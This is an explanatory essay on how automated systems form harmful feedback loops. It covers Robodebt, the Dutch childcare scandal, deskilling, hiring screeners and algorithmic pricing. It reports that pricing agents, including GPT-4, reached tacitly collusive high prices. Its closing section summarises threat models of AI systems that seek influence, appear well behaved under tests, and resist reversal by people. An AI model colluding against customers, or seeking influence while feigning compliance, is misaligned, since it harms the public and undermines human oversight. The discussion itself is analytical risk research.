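In mathematics and programming, developers can generate far more training data than people have written without simply recycling a model's mistakes. A model proposes many proofs or programs, a proof checker or a set of tests rejects the failures, and the next model trains on the rest. The checker's rules do not change with the model's output, so they provide the stable outside reference that the bell-curve example lacks. Models trained this way can go beyond copying their predecessors and produce correct results that no person had written down.

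This protection depends on what the check covers. A proof checker verifies every step, whereas a program can pass its tests and still fail on cases the tests omit. Checking for correctness also doesn't preserve variety, since a thousand valid proofs may all use the same technique. Only a fluent speaker can judge whether a Greenlandic sentence sounds natural, and Wehr thought that perhaps only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed to the edition he closed.

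## Why do institutions keep relying on an automated system that is doing harm?

A faulty government decision stands until the person who receives it persuades officials or a court that it is wrong. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to expose the errors in the home-care software. In Australia, the government kept a much larger scheme running for almost three years after the press had reported many examples of its mistakes.

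The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019 of owing the government money for overpaid benefits. It used simple automation without machine learning. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

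### How averaging created false debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits according to the income people reported each fortnight. Under Robodebt, it compared those reports with the totals employers had sent to the tax office. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

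Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits, so she owes nothing. But averaging her yearly total of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, and DHS could add a 10% penalty.

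The law based each payment on what a person had actually earned in that fortnight. Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but many people claim benefits because their pay has changed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, noted in The Conversation that averaging suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

DHS designed the software to average incomes. The online system also had bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Fixing these bugs would not have changed the waiter's false debt, because the debt came from the averaging.

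### How the scheme survived its critics

In May 2015 the government budgeted for A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from a package of welfare measures, and it expected most of that to come from Robodebt. DHS staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting each person and, if necessary, asking employers for exact pay records. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, so the savings depended on removing most of this manual work. In September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year.

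The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that DHS had the power to demand records from employers. DHS instead left recipients to disprove their debts. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

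Many people never responded to the letters. Some had moved house, and others no longer checked an account they had stopped needing years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. DHS used an averaged income for those who didn't reply, and often raised a debt against them, even though in most systems such a low response rate would be a sign that the letters were not working. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

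Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had received legal advice against averaging.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet omits averaging and states that no new law is needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups report demonstrably wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics in the media |
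| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | DHS reconsiders those people's debts and keeps averaging other people's incomes |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, drafts advice that averaging is not permissible | DSS neither has the advice completed nor acts on it |

The scheme's savings target grew to A$4.7 billion, according to AAP News, but the commission estimated that the scheme saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The prime minister and Minister Shorten presented these findings in July 2023 (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The prime minister also quoted the commission's account of evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme.

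### Which parts of Robodebt formed a loop?

In the debt calculation, one person's false debt had no effect on the next person's, and averaging would have produced the same error for the waiter in 2019 as in 2016. The savings target, the loss of staff checks and the reversed burden of proof made the errors numerous and hard to challenge, but the errors did not then strengthen those causes.

The dates give little support to the idea of a feedback loop through the budget, in which false debts would look like savings and so justify more debt notices. The government first extended the scheme to more financial years in its 2015 mid-year budget update, before the online system existed. The Royal Commission attributes the extensions to an assumption that large discrepancies in those years must mean large debts.

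The way officials defended the scheme is better evidence of a loop. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, investigated it. DSS gave him a new in-house legal opinion in favour of averaging and at first withheld the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials falsely told him that DHS had since changed the proposal to meet the lawyers' concerns. DHS staff also contributed a good deal to his report, which concluded in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law.

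Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was legal. The report repeated the departments' own claims, which now carried an independent official's authority. People in the lock-in model similarly mistake their own recycled opinions for fresh evidence. When the Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, the departments put him off, and DHS persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

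Some of the people who misled others did so intentionally. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had intentionally misled DSS while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation.

Appeals should have worked as a damping loop, but a successful appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing the method that was producing everyone else's. DHS did not appeal against the tribunal's rulings, although doing so could have led to a decision on averaging itself. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other people could not use them.

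Fear of the cost may have created another reinforcing loop, since each month of averaging added to what the government would have to refund if it admitted the mistake. This is an inference from the sums involved. The commission put more emphasis on public servants' eagerness to please ministers who wanted savings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay far more childcare benefit than their mistakes justified. A machine-learning algorithm caused only part of the harm, though people often cite the case as an algorithmic scandal.

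The tax office used a risk model to score applications for benefits, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning and criticises its use of nationality as a risk factor. Reviewers were not told why an application had scored highly, which made the score difficult to question.

Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the recovery rules allowed the tax office to reclaim the entire year's benefit. For example, a family that had received €10,000 and could document only €900 of its €1,000 share might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also judged that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them ordinary payment plans.

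The tax office would still have ruined families over small mistakes if it had used a fair risk model with the same recovery rules, though perhaps different families. Proportionate rules would have made the bills much smaller, but foreign parents would still have faced unfair scrutiny under the same model. Many families also came under suspicion without the model, because the tax office stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childminding agency it was investigating.

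The recovery rules caused harm without forming a feedback loop. The risk model could have formed a loop like the one in predictive policing if the tax office trained it on mistakes that reviewers found mainly in files the model had selected. How much this amplified the bias is unknown.

The clearer feedback loop was between the tax office and the courts. The tax office read the law as requiring full repayment, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading for years. Officials could then cite the rulings as a reason not to soften their approach. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the law had not required such harshness and that the administrative courts had helped to prolong it.

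### When reliance weakens the people who check

Robodebt removed most of the staff who might have noticed its mistakes. Many institutions instead keep a person to review what a machine recommends, but this protection can weaken with use. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. People who rely on the machine also get less practice at doing the work themselves, which makes its errors harder for them to catch.

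An automated system can gain trust because its reviewers miss more of its errors. Suppose a machine makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A well-practised reviewer catches 8 of them and sees an error rate of 0.8%. After a few years of mostly agreeing with the machine, the same reviewer catches only 4 and sees an error rate of 0.4%. The machine now looks twice as reliable even though it has not improved, which gives the reviewer a reason to check it even less. The loop dampens this trust if missed errors soon come to light in some other way, such as a patient returning with symptoms.

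The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths, which was on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, when doctors were still getting used to it.

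| Examinations | Number | Share that found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

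However, the study was observational, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between periods of about the same length. Doctors may have worked faster, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture.

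The figures for examinations with AI add to this doubt. An analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. Yet doctors in Poland found adenomas less often with AI than the same group had without it a few months earlier. If only their unaided skill had declined, AI should have made up for more of the loss. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually high figure returns to normal. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

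Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. When discussing other explanations, the researchers argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time, which also counts against deskilling within three months. A lapse of attention seems more plausible, and doctors can recover from that much faster than from a loss of skill. The researchers suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused when they work without AI, and they cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

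The study also tested only half of the loop. It measured how well doctors worked without AI after using it, but not whether poorer performance made them rely on AI more. Co-author Yuichi Mori told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

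### When designers leave out what workers know

An organisation can also lose sight of skills its workers still have. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in social work, home care and school teaching, where most workers are women and pay is low for the education required. Managers and developers underestimate what the workers know, so they leave them out of the design, and the resulting tool fits the work badly. Managers then blame the workers for the tool's failures, or judge the tool by measures that miss what the workers do. Either response lowers the workers' standing before the next tool arrives. Kawakami and colleagues call this a negative feedback loop because it is harmful, though engineers would call it reinforcing.

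Their most detailed example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps US social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It gives each case a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. But the workers were trained and legally required to judge immediate danger instead. The agency asked workers for their opinions of the tool only after developers had built the model, and it used surveys that mainly checked whether the workers had understood a short training session.

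One worker said that workers who reported a doubtful score were usually told why the score was right. Workers also feared losing their jobs if they disagreed with the tool too often, so they voiced disagreement only in the cases that mattered most to them. An agency manager who counted these disagreements would therefore see fewer than workers actually had, and might conclude that the tool was accurate.

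Doctors have had more power to break this kind of loop. For decades, researchers built decision tools without consulting them, and doctors ignored the tools. Kawakami and colleagues argue that this refusal gave developers a reason to find out what doctors needed. Home health aides have had no such influence. Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that found only nine studies of technology to support aides, and in seven of those, aides were one of several intended user groups.

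The account rests on published case studies and the researchers' own fieldwork, in occupations they chose because they had worked with them. It gives good evidence that developers left workers out and that the tools were worse as a result. It is less certain that the failures then lowered managers' respect for the workers, because nobody measured this. Hospitals may also have had reasons other than respect for consulting doctors, such as the money at stake in doctors' decisions.

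Robodebt fits the first half of this account. Its designers treated compliance officers' checks as a cost to remove, although those officers knew how to tell a discrepancy from a debt. Shorten recalled that one frontline worker, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns to the head of DHS. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

### What finally stopped the harm

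Two claimants, Masterton and Amato, challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt as zero in the hope of ending her case, but the case had already led government lawyers to recommend seeking the Solicitor-General's advice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts this way, and settled Amato's case with a court declaration matching that advice. The announcement came about five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the first wave of press reports.

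Dutch parents waited about as long. The lawyer Eva González Pérez began challenging the tax office on behalf of families in 2014. In August 2017, four months after the Australian Ombudsman endorsed Robodebt, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax office's conduct and called for compensation. The Dutch report was accurate, but it did not end the harm either. The newspaper Trouw, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament pursued the story from 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law, and in January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over the scandal.

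Repayment took longer still. In May 2020 the Australian government announced that it would cancel the debts based on averaging, about A$1.75 billion in all, and refund the A$746 million that some 381,000 people had already paid. In June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

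## What happens when competing AI systems react to one another?

Most of the loops described so far pass through people who click, complain or give up. When competing companies automate the same decision, one program's output can directly become another's input, as happened for a few minutes in the Flash Crash. Pricing software can keep such a loop running for years. Rival sellers may then charge more than they would under ordinary competition without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion.

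### How two programs can arrive at high prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

A separate program set each firm's price. It used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of 3,375 values, one for each of 15 possible prices after each of the 225 pairs of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period. Each value estimates the profit that will follow, now and later. Every period has three steps:

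1. The program looks up the two prices from the previous period.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random. These experiments become rarer over time.
3. It updates the value of the price it charged:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + 0.95 × best value available next period)

Here α is the learning rate, often 0.15 in the study. The programs had no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. Even so, their profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

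To find out why neither firm undercut the other, the researchers forced one firm's program to cut its price for a single period. Under the simulation's demand formula, with 100 potential customers, two firms that both charge 1.78 earn 32.3 each. If one cuts its price to 1.58, it earns 35.5 in that period. In the next period, the other firm responds by dropping its price to about 1.55, the first charges about the same, and each earns about 25.4. Compared with staying at 1.78, the first firm gains 3.2 in the first period and loses 6.9 in the second, and prices usually take five to seven periods to recover. Cuts like this left the firm that made them worse off in more than 95% of cases.

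This is a damping loop, but it restores the high price, which benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

Programs priced almost competitively when they had no record of past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, or when they gave little weight to future profits. Both results fit the idea that punishing price cuts keeps prices high. The effect weakened but persisted with more competitors, with a profit gain of 85% for two firms, 64% for three and 56% for four.

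In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced both the high prices and the apparent punishment, but cast doubt on the punishment as the explanation for the prices. They switched off learning and tested the finished programs. They concluded that prices stay high because the programs never try profitable price cuts, and that the punishment deters only a cut no profit-maximising firm would choose. If they are right, a better learner could profit by undercutting these programs. Calvano and colleagues had considered that possibility and calculated that their programs were typically within 0.5% of the best possible response, which would leave a better learner little to gain.

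### Could this happen in a real market?

The pricing programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, the programs would take 97 years to learn. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also describes Q-learning as impractical to train in a live market.

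Companies could train the programs in a simulation first, but this helps less than expected. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes a more advanced class of algorithms that learned collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs.

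The simulated market is also unusually simple. Both firms change their prices at the same time, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found less collusion between Q-learning programs when they updated at separate, random times. Most studies cover only two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out. A more basic problem is that researchers don't know which pricing algorithms companies use, which *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) names as its greatest limitation.

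### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared stations that adopted the software with stations that did not.

No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from the stations' behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, explains that the team looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly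 in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may also have better managers, which could raise profits anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated the effect of adoption using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they treated as a sign of whether the brand's headquarters was supporting the change.

Adopting the software raised margins, the gap between the selling price and the station's costs, by about 15%. But stations with no local competitor saw no measurable gain, which suggests that the software did more than forecast demand well. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In those markets, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

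The timing also suggests learning. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. At one price change an hour, a year allows roughly 8,800 changes, about 1% of what Calvano's programs needed, so the stations' software was probably not learning from scratch, as those programs did.

These results are strong evidence that the software weakened competition, but they do not show how. The stations may have used separate programs that adapted to one another, or they may have used the same vendor's program. Clark and Ershov call for a census of the software to find out which. The researchers also knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company.

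### Language models need no training period

A company can now ask a general-purpose language model to set its prices, which removes the objection about learning time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw up to 100 past periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

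The researchers ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. The other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price. An update to the study tested the profitability prompt again with GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

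| Pricing | Average price | Combined profit of both firms, per period |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reminded to protect profit | 1.79 | 54.4 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 67.5 |

The agents' notes suggested a cause. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while one recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influenced prices, though each change was only about 4% of the monopoly markup.

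The retaliation that the agents expected was mild in practice. Among agents with the profitability prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 in the next period. When the researchers matched the two prompts against each other, the agent that had been told lower prices increase sales volume charged less and earned more than its opponent. Larger cuts might have provoked a stronger response, but these results suggest that caution kept prices high at least as much as actual retaliation did.

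Such prices might not last if merchants noticed the caution, because they could tell their agents to undercut rivals and competition might return. But few merchants would know to look for it, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. Their experiment covers a simple market with one fixed length, but they report that several airlines have already adopted generative AI pricing tools.

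### RealPage: one vendor, many landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In a lawsuit filed in 2024, the Justice Department alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. The competitors were allegedly linked through a shared vendor, unlike in the simulations, where each program worked alone and saw only its rival's public prices.

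The difference matters in law. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws target communication between competitors, so a company that independently adopts pricing software usually does not break them, even if prices rise. An arrangement to pool confidential data is much closer to an ordinary cartel.

Shared data could also create a feedback loop. If many landlords accept a recommended increase, their new leases enter the data, and the software may treat the higher rents as evidence of a stronger market. Nobody has established in court how much this happened.

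RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The law firm Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that RealPage's live recommendations may use only a landlord's own data and public information. RealPage must also stop training its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

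Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies denied wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*), the court had not decided who was right.

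The federal terms stop programs from influencing each other through confidential data, but they would still allow programs to react to each other's public prices, as the German stations' software could.

### AI applications against AI screening

In hiring, applicants and employers want different things, and each side's use of AI gives the other a reason to use more. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 20 jobs, and 100 employers each interview five people. Each employer gets 200 applications, and each applicant averages half an interview. If AI lets everyone send 40 applications, each employer gets 400, but applicants still average half an interview. Someone who keeps sending 20 while the others send 40 can expect a quarter of an interview.

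An employer needs 33 hours to read 400 applications at five minutes each, so it has good reason to buy screening software. Applicants who expect software to reject them have good reason to apply more widely and to tailor their applications to the software. The effort of writing an application used to limit this loop, but AI has removed most of that effort.

*Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés* (Kessler, The New York Times, 2025) reported that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier. AI may not explain all of the increase, because people also apply for more jobs when the job market is weak.

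Applications have also become less informative. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an online labour platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely, and employers called them back more often. But across the platform, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 51%. Employers gave more weight to past work, which limits the harm to employers but presumably makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

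In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated how hiring on Freelancer.com, a site for short-term projects, could change if written applications stopped being informative. Before language models, employers there would pay more for a worker who sent a tailored application, but afterwards they would not. In a simulation of the site where written applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real employers can still use reviews and work histories.

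Screening models may push applicants further towards using AI to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models tend to choose résumés they wrote themselves over those written by people, even when the quality is similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple changes cut the bias by more than half.

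Each link in this loop has some evidence supporting it, but no study has tested the whole loop by measuring whether an employer's use of screening software makes the employer's later applicants use more AI.

### When every employer uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's screener wrongly rejects 30% of them.

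| Screeners | Average rejections per person | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent ones | 3 | 0.006 |
| Ten that share one blind spot | 3 | 100 |
| Ten identical ones | 3 | 300 |

If the ten screeners are independent, the chance that all of them reject someone is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If they are identical, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all. In the middle row, all ten misjudge the same tenth of applicants, which shuts out 100 people, and each independently misjudges 22% of the rest.

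Each employer sees the same result in all three cases, because its own screener rejects 300 of the 1,000 applicants. As with refused borrowers, rejected applicants can show that the rejection was wrong only if a competitor accepts them. Identical screeners reject the same people, so even the employers' combined records lack that evidence.

Ten identical screeners are an extreme case. Employers look for different skills, set different cut-offs and still use human recruiters, though recruiters can share prejudices too. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured shared failures by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems were independent. In tests on standard datasets, sharing training data reliably made models more likely to fail the same people. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending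 on how developers adapted it.

Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

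Employers that each choose the best hiring tool for themselves can all end up hiring worse people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one after the other from the same candidates. Each can use its own evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. If both use the algorithm and it overrates a weak candidate, the second firm overrates that candidate too, when an independent evaluation might have caught the mistake. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both hire worse people on average than if neither had used it.

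## Could such loops add up to a catastrophe?

If two firms share a hiring algorithm and both end up with worse staff, neither can fix the problem alone, because a firm that drops the algorithm while its rival keeps it does even worse. Some researchers think whole societies could get stuck in a similar way, and they fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. No loop documented so far has done damage close to that scale, so the argument is about how loops might combine and whether people could still stop them.

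### When changing one person's behaviour would not help

In 2019 many analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They cited one account of how the First World War began, in which European armies relied on railways whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This made a defensive decision hard to tell from an aggressive one. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, though historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

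Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such a risk structural. They argue that in many situations the danger would have been about the same even if one person had acted differently. As with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

AI can make countries more likely to escalate a conflict. If it let one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so escalate first in a crisis, perhaps without using any AI itself. Competition can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that if it was too sensitive, the car would look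 bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

Together these two effects would form a reinforcing loop, in which AI intensifies competition and competition makes AI less safe. The evidence for one effect is stronger than for the other, because the Uber crash happened and the nuclear crisis is hypothetical. Structural risk is also not a separate kind of event, since the Uber crash was an accident too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

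### Getting what you can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described two ways in which people could lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover.

The first starts from the limits of trial and error. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure success. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so progress on goals that are easy to measure further outpaces progress on those that are not. Companies then pursue profit by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.

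At first people notice when such a proxy fails and repair it. As the systems become more complex, repairs also come to depend on machine learning, which is itself optimised for measurable goals. Eventually millions of systems optimising the old measures obstruct large-scale attempts at reform, and what people intend has little effect on where society goes.

The early steps of Christiano's argument have happened on a small scale at Facebook, which judged a proposed fix to its feed by its effect on the engagement measure that had caused the complaints. The later steps have no such counterpart, because they require that managers can neither understand a fix nor adopt it, and Facebook's managers could understand this one and were free to adopt it.

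His second story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system seeking influence for its own ends would also score well, because good performance would win it more influence. Tests for good behaviour would then favour systems that merely appear well behaved. Once society depended on many such systems, a war or a serious cyberattack could make some of them fail. Those failures would worsen the shock and make other systems fail, until people could no longer recover.

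Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. In the comments on his post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would get AI to do what they intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why a society that had gone wrong might be unable to turn back. If people had delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that did not want the change reversed, and the AIs could prevent it.

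### Production that continues whoever runs it

Critch (2021) put competition at the centre of the problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process continues regardless of which people or machines carry out its steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, it hardly matters who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

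Critch's main story, the "production web", has five steps:

1. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that do without it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, because they can negotiate faster than companies run by people.
3. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these companies.
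4. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone.
5. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not gradually run out.

Critch then retells the story with changes. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The story ends the same way each time, so making one company's AI safer may not be enough, and he recommends reducing competitive pressure as well.

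A company that automates less than its rivals loses business until it catches up or closes. Competition therefore acts as a damping loop that keeps companies close to the market's level of automation, while that level keeps rising. The pricing programs that punished price cuts kept prices high in much the same way.

The last step is the weakest. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, they would not let it destroy their drinking water, and they could spend their profits on protecting the water. Critch avoids this objection by assuming that the companies' real objectives lie in opaque networks that even their boards cannot interpret. So his story depends on AI systems with the wrong goals as well as on competition.

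### What happens when institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They first ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do, a question that earlier accounts mostly leave aside, and they give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that doesn't. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

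**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI does that work for less money, the income goes elsewhere, and production eventually shifts away from serving them. Expectations can speed the change. When people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, which leaves fewer skilled workers and increases the need for AI.

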